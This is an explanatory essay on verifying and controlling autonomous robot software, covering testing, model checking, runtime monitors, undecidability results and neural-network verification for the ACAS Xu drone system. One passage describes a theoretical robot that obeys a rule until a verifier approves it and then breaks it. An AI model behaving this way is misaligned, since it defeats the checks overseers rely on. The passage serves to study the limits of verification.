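# Why the software of autonomous robots cannot yet be reliably verified or controlled

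## What it means to control a robot's software

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses physical actions without a person approving each one. Self-driving taxis, delivery drones, household helpers and some weapons fit this description. An assembly-line arm usually does not, even if it runs unattended. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) classifies such an arm as automated rather than autonomous, because the factory strictly controls what happens around it and engineers can predict everything it will do. Nobody controls a street that way, so software that chooses a robot's actions there has to cope with whatever happens. The people who build, buy or license that software want to know in advance how it will behave.

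O. V. Tikhanychev (2022), in *Safety Rules of Heuristic Behavior Algorithms as a Prototype of the "Morality" of Robotic Systems*, argues that there are no reliable methods for controlling robots that go on learning by themselves. All the safety methods in use, he writes, assume a fixed, deterministic algorithm, so that the same input always gives the same output and the program in the field is the one the developers tested. This assumption fails when a robot can modify its own algorithm. Developers can then no longer take full responsibility for behaviour that differs from what they tested, and operators cannot take responsibility for a machine whose operating principles they do not fully know. Tikhanychev proposes external rules that the robot would check before each action. He allows that existing methods, even if only organisational ones, may suffice for robots with rigid algorithms and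 for those that learn only under human supervision.

The argument groups together properties that do not always occur together. A neural network is a large formula whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on examples. Once its maker freezes the weights, the network is fixed and for practical purposes deterministic, yet nobody can tell by inspecting the weights what it will do with a new camera image. A program that draws random numbers is not deterministic, but analysts can sometimes compute its chance of failure exactly. Whether Tikhanychev is right therefore depends on whether the checks fail because the software changes, because part of it came from training, or simply because streets are unpredictable.

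Controlling software here means establishing beforehand what it will do, and limiting or correcting it while it runs. A specification is a precise statement of what the robot must or must not do. Verification checks that the software meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification and the system are right for the real task and setting. A robot can pass verification and fail validation. For example, its code may always keep it below a speed limit that is too high for a room full of toddlers. Software is adaptive if its behaviour changes after testing, through learning or updates. Tikhanychev writes about learning, but a robot that receives a new software version every month has also changed since it was tested.

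### One delivery, from sensor to motor

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura et al., 2026), a review of 247 papers on robot testing, uses a robot waiter as an example. The robot has a wheeled base, laser sensors, a depth camera, microphones and an arm with a gripper. It fetches a meal from the kitchen, carries it to a table and waits until somebody unloads it. Its requirements include reaching certain named locations, not crashing into people and never exceeding 0.8 metres per second.

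The delivery starts with sensing. The laser scanner measures distances to nearby objects, and the camera records colour and depth. A localisation program combines the laser scans with wheel measurements to maintain a probability distribution over the robot's possible positions, because the exact position is never available. Engineers commonly write this program by hand, using textbook statistics. To pick out people, tables or a raised hand in the camera image, developers train a neural network on labelled pictures, because nobody has managed to write rules for what a beckoning customer looks like in pixels.

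The software then predicts where the person in the aisle will be two seconds from now. It may do this with one hand-written line of code, based on the assumption that people keep walking at the same speed, or with a network trained on recorded movements. The planning software is usually hand-written. A mission manager breaks "take the soup to table six" into tasks, a route planner searches the map, and another program triggers a search for a new route when a chair blocks the old one. At the lowest level, a short hand-written feedback routine turns the desired speed into motor commands many times a second.

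This division of labour is common but not required. A developer can replace the route planner, or the whole chain, with a learned controller, which is a neural network trained on data to turn sensor readings into actions. Even in the conventional design, the parts are hard to judge separately. Chur and colleagues point out that the components run at the same time but at different rates, and pass messages to one another without waiting, so each component's behaviour depends on what the others have recently sent it.

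The room also depends on what the robot does. When the robot waiter swings left to pass a chair, its camera view changes and a customer steps aside, so its prediction for that customer is suddenly wrong. The robot, its software and its surroundings form a closed loop, in which each action changes the next sensor reading. Scoring a network on a fixed set of photographs doesn't test this, because the network's output doesn't affect the next photograph. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule that a robot must stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. The rule involves what the robot perceives, what it decides and how it executes the decision, and engineers describe each of these levels in different terms. They may be able to verify any one level, but they get stuck when they try to carry the result over to the next.

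### Four ways to check

Testing means running the software on chosen cases and comparing what happens with what should happen. A test of the robot waiter specifies a starting state (map, position, battery), an input such as an order for table six, the expected behaviour, and a final state that counts as success. No finite set of cases can cover every situation in a restaurant. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1969, testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Simulation makes it easier to run many cases, and even a simple one can reveal most known bugs. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison in which a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test, though the comparison could not include bugs that the field test had missed. Rare events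 are harder to test for. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement for fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence by driving alone would take about three million accident-free hours on public roads with unverified software.

Model checking takes a simplified model of the robot, written as a set of states and the steps between them, and searches every state that the model can reach. For the waiter, a state might record where the robot is and whether kitchen staff have confirmed the load. Engineers write the property they care about in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. The formula □(depart → loaded) means that at every moment, if the robot departs with an order, staff have confirmed that the order is on board. If the property fails, the checker can usually print the sequence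 of steps that leads to the failure. The search needs more time and memory as the number of states grows. Twenty yes-or-no facts make about a million combinations, and forty make about a trillion. One team that Luckcuck and colleagues cite needed some ten gigabytes of memory to check each safety property of a domestic robot. The result also holds only for the model, so it does not cover wet floors if the model leaves them out.

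Theorem proving derives the property logically from a description of the system, and can cover infinitely many states at once, such as every speed and distance. Luckcuck and colleagues describe how Mitsch and co-workers used a logic that combines program steps with equations of motion to prove that a ground robot would not collide with stationary or moving obstacles. The theorem prover carried out 85 per cent of the proof steps automatically. A later version allowed for imperfect sensors. Theorem provers require more skill than model checkers, which Luckcuck and colleagues give as the reason they are little used. Researchers have built special tools for neural networks. Computability theory rules out any tool that can settle every property of every program. Model checking and theorem proving are both types of formal verification, which uses proof or an exhaustive search of a model, whereas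 testing uses sample runs.

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program that watches the robot and overrides it when it is about to cross a limit. Engineers can verify this small program without having to verify the larger one it oversees. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe monitors on a robotic arm for grasping space debris, a system with 20 written requirements. The monitors detected faults the team had deliberately injected, and trials on real hardware revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. Leahy and colleagues observe that a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as they should, but cannot by itself determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier from then on, stop altogether or keep to easier roads. Engineers must also specify and verify this fallback action,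 which is what the robot does when it cannot safely go on.

### A braking routine and its precondition

Much of this work rests on one pattern of specification. Farrell and colleagues call it the assumption/guarantee style: the system assumes that some things hold, and in return guarantees that others will hold afterwards. Its classic form is the Hoare triple, after the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

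{P} Q {R}

The triple means that if the precondition P is true when the program Q starts, and Q finishes, then the postcondition R is true at the end.

Let Q be a routine that brakes the waiter to a standstill. Write v for its speed, d for the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, t for the delay before the brakes bite and a for the deceleration they then give. During the delay the robot covers v·t, and while braking it covers v²/2a. The triple is:

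{ d > v·t + v²/2a } brake { v = 0 and d > 0 }

If the gap is longer than the stopping distance, the robot stops with some gap left. At the waiter's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with an assumed delay of 0.2 seconds and an assumed deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance is 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48 metres. Because a triple applies only if Q finishes, a routine that ran for ever would satisfy every triple. The engineer must therefore also prove that the braking ends, which it does here after one second.

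This is a respectable guarantee in a restaurant with a dry, level floor and people who stand still. A faster delivery robot travelling along a street at 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, needs 13.3 metres to stop on dry asphalt, where the brakes might give a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. It needs 38.3 metres on ice, where they might give 1.5. The precondition depends on this deceleration, a, and the software may not have the true value of a until the wheels start to slide.

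If a pedestrian walks towards the robot at speed w, the distance required by the precondition grows by w·(t + v/a), which on dry asphalt adds another 3.3 metres at an ordinary walking pace of 1.5 metres per second. Engineers must also decide the largest w to allow for, given cyclists, dogs and running children. The software never has the true distance d, only an estimate from a perception system that may have missed the person altogether, so the precondition also needs a clause requiring that the robot has detected everyone ahead. Nobody can write that clause in terms of pixels, because nobody has defined a person that way, and the robot relies on a trained network instead. A child may also step out from between parked cars at a distance already shorter than the stopping distance. P is then false from the moment the robot could first react, and the triple guarantees nothing. Engineers could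 assume a hidden child behind every parked car, but the robot would hardly move. Luckcuck and colleagues note this trade-off between a safe robot and one so restricted that it is useless.

Tikhanychev objects to the Hoare triple because it requires a description of all possible behaviours without exception, which he considers impossible in most cases. The objection is not quite right, since one inequality covered infinitely many speeds and distances without listing any of them. The difficulty is knowing that the street satisfies the inequality. It remains even though the braking routine is a few lines long, deterministic and never changes, so adaptation is not the cause, at least in this case.

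Engineers usually respond by stating an operating domain, the conditions (places, speeds, weather) in which the robot should work. The precondition then has to hold only within that domain. Farrell and colleagues observe that most autonomous systems in use are reliable only within such limits, which they regard as deliberate and often appropriate choices. That seems fair, but someone still has to detect when the robot has left the domain.

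### What researchers have verified so far

Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, reviewed the literature from 2007 to 2024. They narrowed 20,764 search results to 181 papers by removing duplicates, filtering by keyword and reading. Of these, 130 used model checking, 24 used runtime verification (monitoring a running system against a formal property) and 18 used theorem proving, with some papers using more than one method. Only 31 papers applied formal methods to a learned component of a robot, with no more than six published in any year.

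About one paper in six touched the part of the robot that people find hardest to specify. The search terms named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, which may have favoured those methods, and the search left out two large databases because they did not suit bulk searching. A count of papers also measures what researchers have tried and is weak evidence of how many working robots run verified software. Still, the same pattern appears in a quite different sample. Farrell and colleagues compare eleven case studies from a 2024 workshop, including the debris-grasping arm, a mine-inspection drone and a robot for nuclear sites, and mark machine learning as "not central" in eight of them.

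The 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues is now mainly useful as history. They examined 156 papers, kept 63, and counted 32 uses of model checking against three each of theorem proving and runtime monitoring. A later survey by Azaiez and colleagues, who include two of the earlier authors, searched more broadly, which they warn makes direct comparison awkward. Model checking was the most common method in both surveys. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest it is popular because the tools run automatically and the idea of checking every state is easy to explain to people who have never seen a formal proof. Papers on runtime verification increased markedly from 2013 onwards. Azaiez and colleagues link this to robots becoming more complex and working in harder environments, where checks made at the design stage cover less of what happens.

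Neither survey supports Tikhanychev's claim that *all* current methods presuppose an unchanging algorithm. By 2019 researchers had verified templates for robots that monitor themselves and replan, and had proposed running a model checker on board while the robot adapts. Farrell and colleagues add incremental model checking, which can deal with certain forms of change, and "shields" that provably constrain a learning system both in training and in use. His narrower point, that change is a problem for verification, still holds. The same report lists change among the open problems, because a robot that operates outside the assumptions of its verification can invalidate the results. Leahy and colleagues imagine a robot that assesses how far its learning has weakened the original verification, and perhaps repeats the checks itself, but they note that this self-checking would also have to be verified.

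### Requirements, models, tools, and the problem of change

Leahy and colleagues sort the open challenges of verification into three groups: requirements, models and tools. Requirements come first because verification cannot start without them, but people have never had to define the "reasonable" behaviour they expect from a human driver. Models are the simplified descriptions of the robot and its world on which much of the checking depends. Their builders cannot include what they have not thought of, and they lack good methods for detecting when a model no longer matches what it describes. Tools, in this grouping, also include techniques and algorithms. Engineers have long-standing measures of how thoroughly a test exercises ordinary code, but no settled equivalent for the models a robot's planner uses.

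The grouping suits research planning. For judging a particular method of control on a particular robot, it is more useful to ask whether anyone can write down the requirement, whether anyone can show that the robot meets it, and whether the robot still meets it after a change.

The answers can differ for requirements on the same machine. "Never exceed 0.8 metres per second" is easy to write, and fairly easy to verify if the limit sits in the hand-written motor routine, where retraining the camera network does not affect it. "Do not crash into people" is short in English but, as the braking example showed, takes much more to express in terms that software can evaluate. Farrell and colleagues mention a requirement to be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate, which nobody can yet write precisely enough to prove that a robot meets it. Recognising a customer's gesture falls in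 between. The developers can measure it on a set of recorded gestures, but they have to measure it again after each retraining because the old version's score is weak evidence about the new one.

A robot can also become unsafe without any change to its software. Its brake pads wear, which lowers the braking deceleration a in the precondition. The restaurant lays a new carpet or opens a terrace with an unmapped slope. In each case the proof about the braking routine remains valid, but the robot waiter may still hit someone.

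## A theorem on what no checking method can decide

Somebody who understood the braking routine wrote the proof about it. A licensing authority with hundreds of robots to approve would rather have a general tool that reads any robot's program and reports, correctly and in finite time, whether the robot will always obey a given rule. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) proves that no such tool can exist for most rules worth checking, including the rules of the road. Its proof assumes unlimited computing power and rules out only a method that works for all programs, so it may still be possible to prove that a particular program obeys a rule.

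### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to find a method that determines which will happen for any program and any input. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still running after a year may finish the next day.

Alan Turing showed that no method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose a program D could do this. Someone could then write a program G that takes a program's text and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. G loops for ever if D answers "halts" and stops if D answers "runs for ever". When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what D answers, so D is not always correct. Mathematicians call a question undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

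In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to nearly everything people might ask about what programs do. A property is semantic if it depends on what a program computes, not on how its text is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a property: whether a program ever outputs the letter X. A program's length, which anyone can measure, is not a semantic property.

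Rice's theorem deals with programs that take an input and compute a result. A robot's program may never finish, must respond to each sensor reading within a limited time, and usually cannot be combined with another robot's program. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen therefore needed a separate proof.

### A robot as an endless stream

In their model a robot repeats one cycle for ever. In each cycle it reads a situation s from its input ports and writes a response b to its output ports, and a fixed limit applies to the number of instructions per cycle. One possible response is to idle. Over its life the robot produces a stream:

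(s₀, b₀) (s₁, b₁) (s₂, b₂) …

For a car, s₀ might be "red light ahead, 30 km/h" and b₀ "brake". Different surroundings lead to different streams, so the robot's behaviour is the set L(R) of all the streams it could produce. A property P is a rule, and L(P) is the set of all streams that obey it. The robot satisfies P if L(R) ⊆ L(P), which means that it obeys the rule in all surroundings.

A property is non-trivial here if at least one robot satisfies it and at least one does not. The theorem also requires it to be "regular", which involves two conditions:

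- A stream that breaks the rule still breaks it if a finite spell of idling comes first. A car that parks for an hour and then runs a red light has still run a red light. "Wait ten seconds after being switched on before moving" fails this condition, because ten seconds of idling turn a violation into compliance.
- An endless stream of idling that breaks the rule still breaks it if a finite spell of activity comes first. "Deliver every order" meets this condition. "Deliver at least one meal" does not, since one delivery beforehand is enough to satisfy it.

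The theorem is that if a property is regular and non-trivial, no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether the robot satisfies it. Most traffic and safety rules are both, and so is the robot waiter's speed limit of 0.8 metres per second.

### A car that waits for an unrelated computation

The proof shows that anyone with such an algorithm could solve the halting problem. Take the rule "obey the traffic laws", and assume that a car which never leaves its parking space obeys them. Let N be a program that runs red lights. For any computation e, which need have nothing to do with driving, build a car M(e) as follows:

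1. In every cycle, M(e) stays parked and carries out the next hundred steps of e.
2. If e halts, M(e) switches to program N and drives off.

If e never halts, the car stays parked forever and breaks no law. If e halts, the car starts to drive like N, and because the rule is regular, this breaks the law however long the car was parked first. So M(e) obeys the traffic laws exactly when e runs forever. A perfect checker for traffic laws could therefore be applied to M(e) to determine whether e halts, for every e. Turing proved that no method can do this, so the checker cannot exist. For a rule that idling breaks, such as "deliver every order", the construction is reversed, so that the robot works properly while e runs and goes idle permanently once e halts.

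Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, had already described a robot that behaves normally while it computes. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, supplies a suitable computation. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, and nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. Put together, they give this car:

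```
found = no
repeat for ever:
    read the sensors
    if found = no:
        drive by the traffic laws
        do 100 more steps of the search for an even number
            above 2 that is not the sum of two primes
        if the search has succeeded: found = yes
    else:
        drive as before, but ignore red lights
```

The program is deterministic, contains no neural network and never receives an update, and every line of it is legible. Yet nobody can currently prove that the car will always stop at red lights, because such a proof would also prove Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven. This form of unverifiability therefore affects even robots with rigid, hand-written software, for which Tikhanychev thought existing methods might suffice. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann explicitly leave learning out of their model because they do not need it.

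Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that their proof also rules out a less ambitious tool, one that eventually approves every law-abiding robot and never approves an offender, but may run forever on some robots. Catching offenders is easier when the rule is a prohibition, since anyone who watches for long enough will see the violation.

### Taking the robot for a test drive

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider a verifier that reads the program and then test-drives the robot in situations the verifier chooses. It may take any amount of time but must eventually stop and answer yes or no. It need not be an algorithm, and this time the robot does not need unlimited memory. They assume that the robot has access to the verifier's progress and verdict, and that a verifier that answers no after one test drive would answer no after any other.

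They then construct a robot that obeys the rule until a verifier approves the robot, and breaks the rule afterwards. Either verdict is therefore wrong, because an approved robot goes on to break the rule and a rejected one never does.

This depends on the robot learning the verdict, which a careful tester could try to prevent. Even if the tester succeeds, ordinary defects can stay hidden from a finite test. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray describe Alice, a driverless Ford van that competed in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for autonomous vehicles. A defect in Alice went unnoticed through more than 300 miles of test-driving. It first appeared during the competition, when the van strayed from its planned path on a left turn and began stuttering in the middle of a busy intersection.

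### Finite memory and state explosion

Real robots have finite memory, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann concede that assuming unlimited memory is "too strong" in practice. In the 2022 proof, the robot can send the computation to a remote machine, but then that machine needs unlimited memory. A program with finite memory has finitely many states, so a checker can in principle go through all of them, and the question becomes decidable.

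Checking every state is rarely practical because of state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as variables are added. Thirty yes-or-no variables give 2³⁰, or about a billion, states, which a model checker that examines a billion states per second can cover in about a second. Sixty variables give about 10¹⁸ states, which would take the same checker more than 36 years. Recording which states it has visited would take 144 petabytes, even at one bit per state. A kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 such variables, which give about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

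Model checkers often avoid this by grouping similar states or leaving out variables irrelevant to the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works for every program. Any checker that is right about all programs with m bits of memory must take on the order of 2^m steps on some of them, and needs roughly m bits of memory itself. Melo and colleagues point out that verifying one computer therefore requires a much larger one, which is also unverified.

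A time limit also makes the question decidable. If the Goldbach car runs 50 cycles a second, it performs 5,000 steps of its search per second. Even if it could test one number per step, it would need over 12 million years to get past the numbers that mathematicians have already checked, so the search poses no danger to its owner. Checking a program by running it is much harder when the robot responds to its surroundings, because its behavior can differ with each sequence of sensor readings. With only ten possible readings per cycle, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences in twenty cycles, which take 0.4 seconds at 50 cycles a second.

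The theorem does not establish how often real software is this hard to check. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction is not typical and comes from programs designed to defeat the checker. This is mildly reassuring, though random programs do not represent a robot's software well.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann also adapt their argument to robots with limited memory. They program a robot to consult the checker before it sends an instruction to another robot running the same program. If the checker answers that the instruction will be legal, the robot sends an illegal one, and vice versa. The contradiction arises only if the robot can use the checker. A certification laboratory could avoid it by using a checker that is too large to run on the robot and that the robot cannot query remotely.

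### Checkers that reject some safe programs

Engineers can reasonably reply that they don't need a verdict on every program. In *Safety and programming languages*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Kästner (2022) writes that undecidability "does not mean you cannot prove the property". He works for AbsInt, which makes the code analyser Astrée. He argues that if a sound analyser reports no use of uninitialised variables, the program contains none, unless the tool itself is faulty.

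A checker is sound if it never passes an unsafe program, and complete if it passes every safe one. As *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) explains, Rice's theorem means that no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound, complete and certain to finish. Safety engineers can give up completeness and accept a checker that rejects some safe programs.

A very simple checker for the waiter's speed limit could accept a program only if every speed command passes through a final instruction that caps it at 0.8. A program it accepts cannot command a higher speed, whatever the planner does. The checker rejects every program without the cap, including a safe one whose planner never commands more than 0.5. The manufacturer can add the cap and resubmit the program.

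More refined analysers track the range of values each variable can take, but they also raise false alarms. Suppose x lies between 0 and 0.8 and a program sets the speed to 0.5 + x − x. The speed is always 0.5, but an analyser that treats each operation separately computes a range from −0.3 to 1.3 and reports a possible violation.

Melo and colleagues extend the idea to whole systems. They propose starting with a finite set of components already proved to have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, which yields an unlimited number of systems that have the property by design. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also call for correctness by construction, and their 2021 report recommends limiting the programs that robots may run. But they go too far in concluding that their results rule out "ethical governors", modules meant to stop a robot from acting unethically as it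 runs. A runtime monitor that blocks forbidden outputs one at a time does not have to predict everything the main program will do.

Restricting the programs works well for a speed cap because one instruction can enforce it, which isn't true of the traffic laws. A checker that rejected every useful driving program would be sound but worthless. Melo and colleagues also assume somebody has already written the rule as a function a computer can evaluate, and they admit that this is the main difficulty in practice.

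### Learned controllers and updates

*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) notes that whether a machine can ever reach an unsafe state is undecidable even when explicit rules control it. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove the same for a small neural network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. In their example, the environment only feeds the network's output back as its next input. This loop lets the network imitate a machine with two counters, whose halting problem is undecidable. The counters must be able to hold arbitrarily large numbers, which a real controller cannot store. For a single pass through a network, the problem is decidable, but it is NP-complete and can take impractically long to solve.

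A proof that a system is safe may no longer apply after an update. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects to Melo and colleagues that deciding whether one finite machine is safe is not enough if the machine rewrites itself, since the guarantee must also cover whatever it becomes. He uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can determine, for every safe self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next change.

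That rules out a universal forecast, but engineers can still check each new version, or prevent updates from changing the code that a proof covers, such as the waiter's speed cap.

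## Proofs about neural networks that steer aircraft

The undecidability theorem does not rule out proofs about one particular program. A neural network with fixed weights is a good candidate for such a proof, because it always finishes and only repeats multiplication, addition and one simple rule. Since 2017 researchers have tested their proof methods on small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The best tools can now prove or disprove every standard property of these networks in under two minutes each, but a drone that follows the networks' advice is still not safe.

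### Forty-five networks in place of a lookup table

Large commercial aircraft already carry a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. ACAS Xu, a version of that system's planned successor for unmanned aircraft, advises only whether to turn left, turn right or carry on. Its developers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft electronics, so they explored replacing it with neural networks, which need less than three megabytes.

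In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe the prototype, which two of them had helped to develop. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction in which it lies, its heading relative to the drone's, and the two speeds. The network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system selects which network to use based on the previous advisory, which has five possibilities, and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, rounded to one of nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. There are therefore 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers.

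Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distance and speed vary continuously, so infinitely many untested inputs lie between any two tested ones. Katz and colleagues wanted a proof that covered every input.

### One neuron, two cases

Each neuron in these networks multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results, and applies a rule known as ReLU (rectified linear unit). If the sum is positive, the neuron passes it on unchanged and counts as active, and if the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero and counts as inactive.

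A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be y:

h₁ = max(0, x)
h₂ = max(0, −x)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the engineers need to know that y never exceeds 1.5. Two neurons with two states each give four cases:

- Both are active. Then x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0, so x = 0 and y = 0.
- Only h₁ is active. Then x lies between 0 and 1 and y = x, so y is at most 1.
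- Only h₂ is active. Then x lies between −1 and 0 and y = −x, so y is again at most 1.
- Both are inactive. This also forces x = 0 and y = 0.

The property holds in all four cases and therefore for every possible input. This method works because the network becomes a linear formula once the state of every neuron is fixed. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then find the largest possible output even with hundreds of variables.

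The number of cases doubles with every neuron, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to avoid most of the splitting. It treats the problem as a linear program and at first allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only after five attempts at repair. Splitting one neuron often determines the cases for others. In the small example, choosing a case for h₁ also determines the case for h₂, because both switch at x = 0. In the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons determined the cases for all the rest.

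No such trick is likely to work for every network. Katz and colleagues prove that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check but that finding one is as hard as a large family of notorious search problems. All known algorithms for these problems take exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and the task is to choose true (1) or false (0) for each letter so that every clause holds. A single neuron can represent a clause:

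1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

This equals 1 if at least one of the letters is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A network that adds up n such clauses can output n only if some choice of letters satisfies them all, so anyone who can verify the property "the output never reaches n" can solve the puzzle. (Katz and colleagues add further neurons to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

### What the ten properties covered

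Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the prototype and ran Reluplex on them.

| | Situation | Required output | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | As in 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
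| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
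| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took about four and a half days of computing in total, or more than two and a half hours per network on average. But the networks were ten times larger than any that earlier methods had handled.

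Reluplex found violations of two properties. For property 8, it found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already suggested this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, Katz and colleagues decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may go on turning even though the intruder is miles away. That may well be harmless, but they dropped the requirement after 35 of 36 networks had failed it, and a licensing authority would want to see the reasons.

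The exact ranges in a property matter as much as its wording. Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, flying at 960 feet per second or more towards a drone flying at 980 or more. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves the drone about 22 feet sideways. So the proof rules out a glaring error in the final second before a collision, but it does not show whether the network gave useful advice half a minute earlier.

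Reluplex can also prove local robustness, which means that no small change to a chosen input alters the network's advisory. Katz and colleagues tested this at five inputs. At one of them, changing each number in the input by up to 0.025 never altered the advisory, but changes of up to 0.05 could. Local robustness later became the usual property to verify in image networks, because it requires no description of what the image shows.

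All these results carry a small reservation because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, which rounds every intermediate result. Reluplex measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and resets its equations if the error grows too large. Katz and colleagues concede that these checks raise confidence in the answers but do not guarantee that they are sound.

### Bounds first, then cases

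Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest. The most successful tools today use bound propagation, which calculates bounds on the network's outputs for a whole range of inputs at once instead of solving for exact values.

In the two-neuron example, x lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and their sum y lies between 0 and 2. These bounds take almost no computation, but they don't settle whether y stays below 1.5. The upper bound is too high because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which no single x can cause. A code analyser makes the same kind of mistake when it raises a false alarm over 0.5 + x − x.

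Branch and bound deals with this by cutting the problem into pieces. If x lies between 0 and 1, then h₂ is 0 and y is at most 1. If x lies between −1 and 0, then h₁ is 0 and y is again at most 1. Both pieces are within the limit, so the proof is complete. On a larger network, the tool discards every piece whose bound is within the limit and keeps cutting the others. Meanwhile, it searches for an actual input that breaks the property, and stops if it finds one. If time runs out before it finds such an input or completes the proof, it gives no answer.

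A tool needs fewer cuts when its bounds are tighter. Instead of a fixed range, it can give each neuron a sloping line that the neuron's output never exceeds. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property without cutting. In deep networks the bound is rarely this tight, so the tools adjust the slopes to tighten it, and cut where that is not enough. Graphics processors suit this work because they can process many pieces at the same time.

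### Where verifiers stood in 2026

Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition, using the same problems and hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses sloping bounds with branch and bound.

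ACAS Xu is now one of the easier benchmarks. Its 186 instances test properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. The tools had 116 seconds per instance, and three of them solved all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. PyRAT, which came third overall, proved each of the first 45 instances listed in under three seconds. Not all 47 counterexamples indicate faults, because the competition also checks properties 2, 3 and 4 on networks that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out.

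Tikhanychev claims that safety methods presuppose an unchanging algorithm, and each of these proofs does hold for only one set of weights. But the checks are fast enough that developers who retrain such a small network can repeat them all within hours. Retraining is therefore only an inconvenience, as long as the network stays small and the properties stay the same.

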